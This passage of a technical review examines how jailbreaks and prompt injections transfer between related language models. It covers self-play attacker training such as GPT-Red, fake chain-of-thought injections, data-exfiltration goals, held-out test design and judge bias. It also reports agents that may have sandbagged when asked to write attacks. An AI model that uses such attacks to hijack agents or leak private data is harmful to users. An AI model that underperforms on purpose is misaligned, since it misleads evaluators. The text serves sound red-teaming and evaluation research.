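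transfer rate = 20.3 + 1.09 × starting rate

with both rates in percent. It predicts 40.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 58.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. The actual rates were one to two points higher, which is well within the scatter of the other models. Gemma, for instance, was more than six points above the line.

This correction may remove part of the effect it is meant to reveal. A fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B wrote the starting prompts, so if being related to the target affects success, it could already have affected the starting rates of the two Qwen targets. Two related targets are also too few to rule out a modest effect. Wu and colleagues say that their results do not establish a causal role for family similarity.

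The studies suggest that jailbreaks transfer unusually well from a model to its fine-tuned descendants. They show little sign of a similar advantage between models that share only a developer and a name, after accounting for how vulnerable the target is in general.

Transfer also depends on direction. Prompts developed on model A may work on model B much more often than the reverse, even though the two models are equally related to each other. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes a strong asymmetry of this kind among open-weight targets. Conversations that had jailbroken other models in the study were much less successful against the largest, which had 120 billion parameters. A set of 40 attacks from the same project succeeded at high rates against leading commercial models from other families. The robustness of the source model may therefore matter more than its family when a tester chooses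 where to develop attacks.

### Similarity inside the models

Some researchers compare how models represent text internally instead of sorting them into families. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied 20 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, which form 380 ordered pairs. They later retitled the paper *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

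To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its representation of each one at one of its later layers. For each instruction, they listed its 100 nearest neighbours, the other instructions with the closest representations. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbours that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in either. If the two lists share 50 neighbours, they contain 150 different instructions between them, so the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Because the instructions are harmless, refusals have little influence on this score.

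The team then applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 attack prompts, and ran each prompt ten times on every model. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength on the source model was its average score there, and it counted as a success on the target model if its best score there was at least 0.5.

Angell and colleagues measured transfer with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source does not help predict success on the target.

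Unlike a raw success rate, AUROC does not automatically rise when the target is easy to jailbreak. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 prompts work on a first model and 20 work on each of two others. Of the 20 that work on the second model, 15 also work on the first, and the AUROC is 0.78. Of the 20 that work on the third, six also work on the first, as expected by chance, and the AUROC is 0.50. The second and third models are equally robust, but results on the first model predict only the second's failures.

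No highly similar pair in the study had a low AUROC, though some dissimilar pairs had a high one. The relationship between similarity and AUROC was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. So similar models seem to fail on the same prompts, and general vulnerability probably doesn't explain this. But even dissimilar models can fail on the same prompts, because some prompts are more effective than others.

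Angell and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they changed how similar the models were. They chose three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair, the student, to imitate the other, the teacher.

1. The teacher answered 52,000 harmless instructions.
2. The student trained on those answers, along with 5,120 of its own refusals of harmful requests, so that it would not lose its safety training.
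3. The team identified prompts that were strong on the student and ran them on the teacher, before and after this training.

Similarity rose in all three pairs. In the pair with the largest gain, it went from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to sharing about 59 neighbours out of 100 instead of 44. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student also became more successful against the teacher. This happened with the fixed set of prompts and with new attacks optimised on the student, even though the student's training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

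The teacher stayed the same throughout, so its vulnerability cannot explain the change. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on another model's outputs creates shared weaknesses, as Zou and colleagues had suspected of Vicuna. But training also changed which prompts counted as strong on the student, and if only the best prompts still passed that test, they might have worked better on any model. Running them on an unrelated third model would show how much of the gain was specific to the teacher.

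Similarity may be a poor guide to attack transfer when the models come from different families. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) compared another measure of internal similarity with the success of transferred GCG attacks. The rank correlation was +0.91 within families but −0.34 between them, so more similar pairs from different families tended to have less transfer. Three other similarity measures gave the same pattern. The team excluded some models as outliers. One of the three families is labelled "Eastern", so models in the same family may not share a base model.

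Similarity probably does not protect models from one another's jailbreaks. Wertheizer and colleagues correlated similarity with raw success rates, which also depend on how robust the models are. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If the more capable models in the Wertheizer study were also better defended, they would be similar to one another and few jailbreaks would transfer between them. The correlation would then be negative even if similarity gave no protection. Angell and colleagues used AUROC, which avoids this problem, and that may be why they did not report a similar reversal.

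Wertheizer and colleagues also trained models to represent harmful prompts differently from a chosen reference model. On Mistral-7B, this reduced the success of transferred attacks from 36% to 1.1%. The training also pushed the models towards refusal, and it reduced the success of many attacks that were optimised directly on the defended model and so did not have to transfer. At least part of the improvement therefore came from greater general robustness, so the result does not by itself confirm that shared representations cause transfer.

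### Whether a model can identify its own weak points

Even if an attacker shares all of its target's weaknesses, it can exploit this only if it can identify them. It could, for example, test prompts on a copy of itself before sending them to the target, as Tan and colleagues did with parent models. In PAIR and TAP, however, the attacker sees the target's answers, so even an unrelated attacker can find weaknesses by trial and error.

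The other way is for the attacker to predict how it would respond. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training this ability. In their design, a model receives a rule and writes a prompt meant to make itself break the rule. The same model then answers the prompt, and training rewards it if the answer breaks the rule, so it has to predict its own behaviour to score well.

Pres and colleagues treat this as one case of the general aim of making a model's descriptions of itself match its behavior. For example, if a model predicts that it would refuse one request but not another, that prediction should be correct. They argue for the approach but report no results for attacks. They also give a reason to doubt that current models already have this ability. Language models often overestimate their own chance of answering a question correctly, and predicting which disguise will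 get a request past their own safety training is probably no easier.

*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on self-diagnosis. It tests attacks on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, in simulated settings such as a telecom company or a customer database. The attack may be a harmful instruction from the user, as in a jailbreak, or a prompt injection. It succeeds only if a program confirms that the agent completed the forbidden action.

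When an attack fails, the attacker has to work out why and then write a better one. Kang and colleagues assigned these two jobs either to the session in which the target agent had just dealt with the attack or to a separate session with the same model.

| Diagnoses the failure | Writes the next attack | Success overall | Harmful user instructions | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
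| Target session | Separate session | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Target session | Target session | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |

Success rose by 5.9 points when the target session made the diagnosis. The researchers attribute this to the session's contents, which include the instructions, the tool results, and in some cases the reasoning that led the agent to resist. To check, they removed only the reasoning from the history. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent, success fell from 42% to 25% on harmful user instructions and from 31% to 17% on prompt injections. With GPT-5.1, it fell by 6 and 15 points, respectively.

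The 5.9-point difference reflects the effect of session context, not of kinship between attacker and target. The separate session that made the poorer diagnosis ran the same model but lacked information about the failed attempt. An unrelated model with the full record, including the reasoning, might diagnose the failure just as well. The study did not include unrelated attackers, so its results do not show whether attackers from the target's family do better or worse than others.

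### Refusal and weak effort

The target session was much worse at writing the next attack. When it did this as well as the diagnosis, the success rate fell from 63.2% to 46.2%, and the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%. The safety-trained model probably refused more often because the session by then contained the harmful goal, the agent's safety instructions, and an explanation of what had blocked the last attempt.

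Refusals do not explain every loss, however. GPT-5.1 ran in two agent frameworks, which connect a model to its tools. In OpenClaw, refusals rose from almost none to 84.0% when the target session wrote the attacks. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, they reached only 3.6%, yet success on harmful user instructions fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Even if every refusal had prevented a success, refusals would explain only about four points of that 25-point drop.

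Kang and colleagues describe the rest as consistent with sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The session may have returned a prompt that looked valid but left out the change it had recommended in its own diagnosis. The researchers say they cannot establish a motive from behaviour alone, and there are more ordinary explanations. The separate attacker had instructions designed for the search and a history of earlier attempts, while the target session's context was full of tool results and task instructions, which might make any writing task harder.

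A harmless control task would help separate these explanations. For example, the target session could diagnose why a customer had misunderstood an email and then rewrite the email, while a separate session rewrote it from the same diagnosis. If the target session again did worse, its cluttered context would be a likely cause. If it did worse only on attacks, sandbagging would be more plausible.

The size of the effect also varies a good deal between models. Kang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 on some of the tasks, in two frameworks and with both kinds of attack. Letting the target session write the attacks reduced success by 2.4 to 10.6 points, compared with 17 in the main experiment. In three of the four settings, the target session that did both jobs was also slightly more successful than the two separate sessions, the reverse of the main results. Only the best arrangement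 kept its rank, although the researchers say that the same ordering persists.

The paper's appendix lists the task counts, attack budgets, refusal criteria and number of runs as details still to be supplied, so the smaller differences deserve little weight. The large drop in the main experiment is harder to dismiss because a drop appeared in all three combinations of model and framework, though it was only a few points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

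These results are another reason to run the attacker in its own session, as PAIR does, but an attacker in a separate session may still refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused in 71% to 80% of tasks under all three arrangements, including the one that used separate sessions for everything.

### How an attacker's refusal can pass for the target's robustness

An attack success rate usually counts every goal without a jailbreak as a failure for the attacker. If the attacker refuses to write a prompt, the target never faces an attack on that goal, but the score is the same as if the target had resisted one. Kang and colleagues note that the robustness they measured may partly reflect the behaviour of the model that wrote the attacks.

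Suppose a developer asks a model related to its own to write one attack for each of 100 goals, then records the result of each attack.

| Outcome | Goals |
|---|---|
| The attacker refused to write a prompt | 40 |
| The attacker's output was unusable | 5 |
| The prompt no longer asked for the forbidden help | 15 |
| The target refused a genuine attack | 22 |
| The target answered without giving the forbidden help | 6 |
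| Jailbreak | 12 |

The usual success rate, over all 100 goals, is 12%. But the target faced a genuine attack on only 40 goals, and those attacks succeeded on 12, or 30%. If the attacker had written a genuine prompt for the other 60 goals as well, the total could have been from 12 to 72 successes. The developer can report 12% as this attacker's success rate, but 88% would overstate how often the target resists attack.

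The 30% is also biased if the attacker refuses some kinds of goal more than others. A related attacker might have learned to refuse from the same examples as the target. It would then tend to refuse the goals that the target is best at refusing, and the remaining 40 goals would make the target look weaker than it is. Counting refusals as failures makes the target look stronger than it is. The developer should therefore publish the counts behind both percentages, and could ask a different attacker to write prompts for the 60 missing goals.

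In a search with several rounds, the log has to record every attempt, because a refusal in one round may be followed by a success in the next. For GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw, when the target session wrote the attacks, 84.0% of tasks had a refusal, while attacks succeeded on 56.7% of harmful user instructions and 42.7% of prompt injections. The refusal rate plus either success rate exceeds 100%, so if the rates cover the same tasks, at least a quarter of the tasks included both a refusal and a successful attack. Subtracting the refusal rate for whole tasks from the failures therefore doesn't show how often the target really resisted.

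Weak effort is harder to detect than refusal because the attacker still returns something that looks like an attack. A reviewer who does not know which model wrote each prompt can check whether the prompt asks for the forbidden help and follows the tester's instructions. The tester can also run the prompts on a reference model known to be easy to jailbreak. If the related attacker's prompts fail there but another attacker's prompts for the same goals succeed, the related attacker's prompts are probably weak. If both sets work on the reference model and only the related attacker's prompts fail on the target, weak effort is less likely, and the target may be resisting something specific to the related model's attacks.

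## Training and testing a model against the same attacker

Even a skilled attacker that never refuses can make a target look safer than it is if the developer has already trained the target on that attacker's prompts. Developers deliberately collect prompts that worked, train the target to resist them, and test it again. If the same attacker or its successor writes the new test, a lower success rate may mean only that the target has learned to resist the kinds of prompts that attacker tends to write.

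Suppose one attacker hides 90% of its requests for paper aeroplane instructions in stories and supports the other 10% with claims of official authority. A second attacker uses stories for 20% of its requests and claims of authority for 80%. The target complies with 40% of both kinds of prompt, so both attackers succeed 40% of the time. The developer then trains the target on the first attacker's prompts, after which it complies with 2% of the stories and 30% of the claims of authority. The first attacker's success rate falls to 4.8%, but the second attacker still succeeds 24.4% of the time.

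This error does not depend on the attacker and target being related. An attacker from another company would cause it too if its prompts were in the training data, and a copy of the target would not cause it if they weren't. The crossed design therefore needs a separate term for the overlap:

logit P(success) = attacker effect + target effect + γ if the two are related + τ if the target trained on the attacker's prompts

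A negative τ (tau) means that the attacker does worse against targets trained on its prompts than its skill would predict. Some of the training's benefit may be robustness against every attacker, which would show up in the target effect, while τ covers only the part specific to this attacker. In practice, τ is hard to separate from γ because developers often train their models on attacks from related models, so both terms apply to the same pairs. To tell them apart, a tester needs a related target that never trained on the prompts or an unrelated target that did.

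### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, is an unusually well-documented case of both kinds of connection. It started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against earlier models up to and including GPT-5.5. Its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model. GPT-Red then wrote attacks to train GPT-5.6 and many of the attacks that OpenAI used to test it. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had written attacks to train previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement.

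Most of this work concerns prompt injection, which may be indirect, through content such as an email or a web page, or direct, when the user tries to override the developer's instructions. GPT-Red was also trained on jailbreaks, but less, and the paper reports no jailbreak success rate for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's system card describes a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that work for many different requests. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on that search, but this figure doesn't show how different the search was from the model's training.

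GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which attacker and defenders train against one another. Each round goes as follows.

1. The program chooses an ordinary task, such as finding a document, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It chooses where the hostile text will go, usually in the output of one of the defender's tools, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address.
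3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It submits one final version.
4. The program checks that the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The defender resumes its task with the final attack in place.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task.
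7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose as the attacker found a new strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it. The attacker began with simple attempts to override the system's instructions and later used more elaborate attacks, including the "fake chain-of-thought", in which text imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender mistakes it for its own.

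### Why a single defender narrowed the attacks

When OpenAI ran self-play with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. The same thing happened to the most aggressively trained attacker in Perez and colleagues' 2022 study. Once an attacker finds one reliable pattern, it can earn the reward every time by repeating it, so training does little to encourage others. OpenAI also trained attackers against a fixed defender. These attackers did better against that defender but worse against others, and were more likely to repeat themselves.

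Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, found a similar pattern with one model playing both attacker and defender. They compared attacks that started from 1,000 different prompts. When only the attacker trained, its initially varied attacks converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. When the model trained in both roles, its attacks remained more varied. Training against an opponent that is also learning can therefore prevent some narrowing, but this result doesn't show that the attacks cover what an outsider would try.

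OpenAI's remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack. If no single pattern works on all of them, the attacker has to find each one's weaknesses. To check this, OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models whose weights stayed fixed. It then ran the successful attacks on each model against the other eight, where they did not always work. OpenAI concludes that the attacker had learned to adapt its strategy to its opponent. Some of the failures may instead reflect chance, since an attack that succeeded once by luck would also tend to fail on other models. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing how often each attack works on the other models with how often it works again on its original target.

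The nine-defender test is evidence that GPT-Red's attacks varied from target to target. It does not show how varied the attacks on any one target were, and it cannot reveal strategies that GPT-Red never tried. A model trained on GPT-Red's attacks could therefore still be vulnerable to those strategies.

### What GPT-Red's results suggest about kinship

Results on GPT-5.1 partly separate the effects of kinship from those of training overlap, because OpenAI developed both GPT-5.1 and GPT-Red but did not train GPT-5.1 on attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of a public prompt-injection competition and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. According to the announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, including GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red started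 from. Kinship therefore did not prevent a well-trained attacker from succeeding, but determining whether it helped or hindered the attacker would require a comparison with an equally skilled, unrelated one.

GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 descend from the same weights, so they are almost equally related to a model they attack. Each attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten scenarios that involved stealing data. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to find new attacks. The difference presumably comes from GPT-Red's extra training. A test that used GPT-5.5 as its only attacker would have made the target look safer because GPT-5.5 was less skilled, not because of its kinship with the target.

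### Testing GPT-5.6 at increasing distances from its training

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 differ in how much they share with its training. For indirect injections, the closest test uses the same attacker and kinds of scenario as training, and the most distant uses attacks that people wrote.

| Indirect-injection test | Writer of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, kept out of training | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50% |
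| One dataset kept out of training from each type of task | Apparently GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50% |
| Coding agents, a type of task kept out entirely | Apparently GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50% |
| New attacks in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red | Fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Saved attacks from the competition | People | Resisted 100%, after correction of one grading error |

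The highest result in the first three rows was 89%. OpenAI notes that mislabelled or ambiguous examples can keep even a perfect model from scoring 100%.

For the test in the first row, OpenAI ran each attack several times against another defender and ranked the attacks by average success rate. OpenAI put the weaker half into training and the stronger half into the test. Since GPT-5.6 never trained on the test prompts, it cannot have resisted them by memorising them. But GPT-Red wrote both halves, so GPT-5.6 may still have learned to recognise GPT-Red's habits. The selection also puts GPT-5.6 at a disadvantage, because the test contains only the attacks that succeeded more often against the other defender, and the two models may share weaknesses.

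Holding out a dataset tests whether the model resists injections only in familiar scenarios, though the model could still have seen the same tools and the same kind of work in other datasets. Leaving out coding agents is a stricter test, since these agents run commands and edit files, and GPT-5.6 had not been trained against GPT-Red's attacks in that setting. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of those attacks, which suggests that some of what it learned carries over to new kinds of work, but does not suggest that a different author's attacks would fail as often.

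In the new exercise, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, so a failure to adapt prompts to the new model cannot explain the result. Attacks succeeded less often with each release from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI ran this exercise without the additional safeguards that surround its products, so attacks should have been easier than they would be in practice.

The contest was still uneven because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had finished training before GPT-5.6 existed. GPT-Red could change its prompts during the exercise, but not its weights. Training an attacker against GPT-5.6 would make the test harder, and OpenAI expects that training against more robust models will produce stronger attackers.

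The figure of less than 4% is an average over attempts, whereas the 84% for GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a successful attack. A rate that allows many attempts is usually much higher than a per-attempt average, as with Opus 4.5, so comparing the two numbers directly would exaggerate the improvement.

The saved human attacks are the only ones in the table that GPT-Red's style certainly didn't influence. Resisting all of them rules out the simplest form of overfitting, in which a model recognises only its training attacker's wording. But people wrote these attacks against earlier models and nobody revised them for GPT-5.6, so they give only a lower bound on what people could achieve against it.

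For direct injections, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1 on six benchmarks. Five contain attacks from its own automated attackers, and the sixth, TensorTrust, contains attacks that people wrote in an online game. GPT-5.6 did better on all six. The largest reported gain was on fake chain-of-thought attacks, where resistance rose from 5.2% to 95.9%. Those attacks came from an attacker run that specialised in that strategy, so one would expect training on related attacks to help most there. The gain on TensorTrust is better evidence of general improvement, but the two models are several releases apart and differ in more than training on GPT-Red's attacks.

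According to the announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of the model, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. For the attacks in the first three rows of the table, the corresponding failure rates would be between 11% and nearly 50%. Different kinds of injection and the choice of especially strong attacks could both contribute to the gap. A headline figure for "GPT-Red's attacks" is therefore uninformative unless readers know which attacks it covers.

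### A competitor's test of the same model

An independent comparison casts some doubt on how far the improvement extends. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with its rivals on human-written attacks that OpenAI had not chosen, saved from Gray Swan's newer competition. The chance of a success within 15 attempts was nearly the same for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained with GPT-Red (20.0%), as for its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (20.8%). The two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%.

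We would expect this if GPT-5.6 had mainly learned to resist GPT-Red, but there are other possible explanations. GPT-5.5 had probably already trained on attacks from a precursor of GPT-Red, so the comparison shows only what the latest round added. Because the organisers kept attacks that worked on several models, GPT-5.6 might also have improved against ordinary attacks without improving against the ones they kept.

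Faulty examples are a less likely reason that both GPT models stayed near 20%. Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% on the same attacks, so most of them must be possible to resist. Comparisons between Claude and GPT call for caution because Anthropic, a competitor, helped build the benchmark. This matters less for comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6, since Anthropic had no obvious reason to favour one over the other.

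OpenAI's perfect score on human attacks and Anthropic's 20% are compatible, because the attacks came from different competitions with different scenarios, and OpenAI's paper does not report its result as the chance of a success within 15 attempts. But the contrast shows that one collection of human attacks cannot represent human attackers in general. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own comparison with people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

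### Google's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind had the same problem a year earlier. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore hostile instructions and then tested it with the algorithms that had produced its training attacks.

They used three search methods. The first was a version of TAP that scored each attempt by how closely the target's output matched the desired tool call. The second, Actor-Critic, had one model propose attacks and another suggest improvements, guided by the probability that the target would comply. The third, Beam Search, added random tokens to a simple request and kept those that raised this probability. For training, another model adapted successful attacks from all three methods to thousands of new situations.

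The team separated training from testing in other ways, using different conversations, different private data and some different tools. Training included attacks that misused an email tool but none that misused a calendar tool. The table gives the success rate of the best attack each method found, measured on conversations the method had not used in its search. The goal of these attacks was to obtain a passport number.

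| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate over all six combinations fell from 89% to 42%. But TAP remained almost as successful with the calendar tool, even though Gemini 2.5 had been trained on attacks that began with TAP. The test revealed this weakness despite using the same method as the training, because TAP could search again in a setting that the training had left out. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability may also have limited the improvement against natural-language attacks. They had found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

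The 0% for Beam Search is much harder to interpret, because Gemini 2.5 may have become robust to random tokens in general or only to the kind that this algorithm produces. Telling these apart would require testing with a different algorithm. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same attack algorithms in training and evaluation, and say that any protection against unknown attacks cannot be quantified.

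Before the adaptive tests, the researchers also ran 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. The success rate dropped from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5, even though the prompts involved five tools that were absent from the adversarial training. The researchers write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there. To make the test demanding enough, they needed a new search for attacks against Gemini 2.5 as well as new tools.

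The main text does not name the model that wrote the attacks for TAP and Actor-Critic. If it was a version of Gemini, these tests combined kinship between attacker and target with overlap between training and testing. Beam Search adds random tokens, so it has no writing style that could connect it to the tested model. Its results changed the most after training, which illustrates that overlap can matter even when the attacker has no model family.

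### Anthropic's use of an outside attacker

Anthropic uses Gray Swan's Shade, an attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight, in several of its published tests. The prompt-injection section of the Opus 5 system card does not name the model Shade uses or state whether Anthropic trained Opus 5 on earlier Shade attacks. An attacker from another company may therefore still be related to the target, and the target may have trained on the attacker's prompts.

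The card gives more detail on how Shade prepared its attacks. Shade optimised its coding attacks on earlier models that had faced the same 40 scenarios as Opus 5. Anthropic says that it optimised its computer-use attacks directly on the 14 test cases. When the models used extended thinking and had no added safeguards, Shade succeeded at least once in one of those 14 cases against Opus 5 and in seven against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Familiar scenarios help the attacker, so this overlap makes a target look weaker, whereas training the target on the attacker's prompts makes it look stronger.

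Anthropic's browser test used attacks from professional human red-teamers in 129 environments that the company says its models never saw during training. This test ranks the models differently than Shade's coding test does. All the figures are for models using extended thinking without added safeguards.

| Model | Shade, coding, share of attempts | Human red-teamers, browser, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
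| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.93% |

Mythos 5 looks slightly safer than Opus 5 in the first test and about eight times more vulnerable in the second. The tests differ in their tasks as well as their attackers, so the reversal cannot be attributed to training on Shade's prompts. But a developer who relied only on Shade's coding test would have missed a large weakness in Mythos 5.

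Anthropic does rule out some overlap in another part of the same system card, the alignment assessment, which looks for harmful or deceptive behaviour. The assessment includes an automated audit, in which an investigator model probes the target in about 3,200 sessions, some of them attempts at misuse. Anthropic states that, except where noted, the assessment shares no tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training. This excludes the most direct forms of overlap, but as worded it doesn't require a different model to write the tests. A model given new tools and instructions may keep many of its earlier tendencies.

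## Related judges, and paraphrases that change the request

Two kinds of error can make it look as if a relationship between attacker and target affected the results when it didn't. The judge may misread answers from models related to it, or the attacker may reword a request so that it no longer asks for the forbidden help.

Suppose that attacks truly succeed on 10% of goals against each of two targets. On both targets, the judge wrongly passes 2% of the failed attacks. It recognises 90% of the successes on the first target but only 60% on the second, which belongs to its own family. The reported success rates are:

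first target: 10% × 0.90 + 90% × 0.02 = 10.8%

judge's relative: 10% × 0.60 + 90% × 0.02 = 7.8%

The judge's relative appears 28% less vulnerable, although the two targets are equally easy to jailbreak.

If one judge scores every cell of a crossed design, this error lowers every attacker's measured success rate against the model related to the judge, so it appears in the target effect and leaves γ at about zero. The error is more likely to bias γ when each attacker judges its own attacks, because the judge is then related to the target whenever the attacker is. With two unrelated models, both self-attacks would score 7.8% and both attacks on the other model 10.8%. This would give a γ of −0.36, as though being related to the target had multiplied the attacker's odds of success by 0.70.

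### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

A tester who knows how often the judge errs can work back from the reported rate, p, to the true rate, θ. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it passes. The reported rate is

p = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

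For the first target, this is (10.8 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 10%. For the judge's relative, it is (7.8 − 2) / (60 − 2), also 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic way to use an imperfect test to estimate how common something is.

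To estimate the two error rates, people have to label a sample of answers, preferably without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample needs real successes to measure the TPR and real failures to measure the FPR. Successes are harder to collect. If the true rate is 10%, a random sample of 200 answers contains about 20 successes, and a TPR of 60% measured on 20 answers has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 81%. That uncertainty alone would put the corrected rate for the model related to the judge anywhere from 7% to 16%.

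The tester also needs separate labels for each target. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of labels across models assumes that the judge errs in the same way on all of them. Family bias would break that assumption. If the tester pooled the labels and used an average TPR of 75%, the corrected rates would be 12.1% and 7.9%, further apart than the uncorrected ones.

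The formula works only if the judge does better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. If a judge passes 55% of successes and 45% of failures, a one-point error in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by ten points.

Some judges may be unreliable on difficult answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on attacks against four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. But the human labels covered only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the judges would probably do better on a target model's full output.

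Accuracy varied with the combination of attack and target. When the attack was the unaltered request, a judge built on Llama 2 correctly judged as few as 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with up to 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. This is consistent with judges misreading answers from related models, but the Llama answers may simply have been harder to judge.

False positives, like real successes, accumulate over repeated attempts. One comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* included Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction and the lowest afterwards.

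That correction multiplied the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. It requires labels only for flagged answers, but it cannot add back successful jailbreaks that the judge missed. In the invented example, it would give 9% for the first target and 6% for the judge's relative. Both figures are too low, and they make the relative look a third safer than the first target.

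### Whether judges favour their own family

Most research on family bias in judges concerns the quality of ordinary answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answer 596 prompts and then grade all the answers on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. Three trained people also rated each answer on every quality. The team modelled a judge's score as

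score = α + δⱼ + βⱼS + self-bias + family bias + η + error

S is the average human score for the same answer. The constants α, δⱼ and η account for the general level of the scores, the leniency of judge j and the quality being rated, while βⱼ measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human scores. The self-bias term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family-bias term only when another model in its family did. In a simplified example, people give two answers 0.5 each, βⱼ is 0.8 and the self-bias is 0.25. The judge then gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to another model's.

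Without the human scores, a judge that writes unusually good answers would look biased even if it graded them accurately. After controlling for human scores, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that the Claude and GPT judges favored models from their own families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no such bias. The findings held when the team controlled for answer length or replaced the human scores with scores from judges in other families.

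Many of the effects were small, but most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0 on a scale that ends at 1, so a shift of 0.02 could change a ranking. The human scores are also imperfect, and if the raters missed real differences in quality that the judges noticed, the model could count those differences as bias.

A later study, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), found family bias in Llama too. It used two sizes of model from each of four open-weight families and had judges choose between pairs of answers that never included their own. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them an average of 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 points. The same difference was 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for Yi and 3.4 for Llama.

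Comparing judges on the same family's answers removes differences in answer quality, much as the crossed design removes differences in skill between attackers. The gap between a judge's support for its own family and its support for other families is misleading because it also reflects answer quality. That gap is 16.0 points for the Qwen judge and −0.4 for the Yi judge, mostly because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

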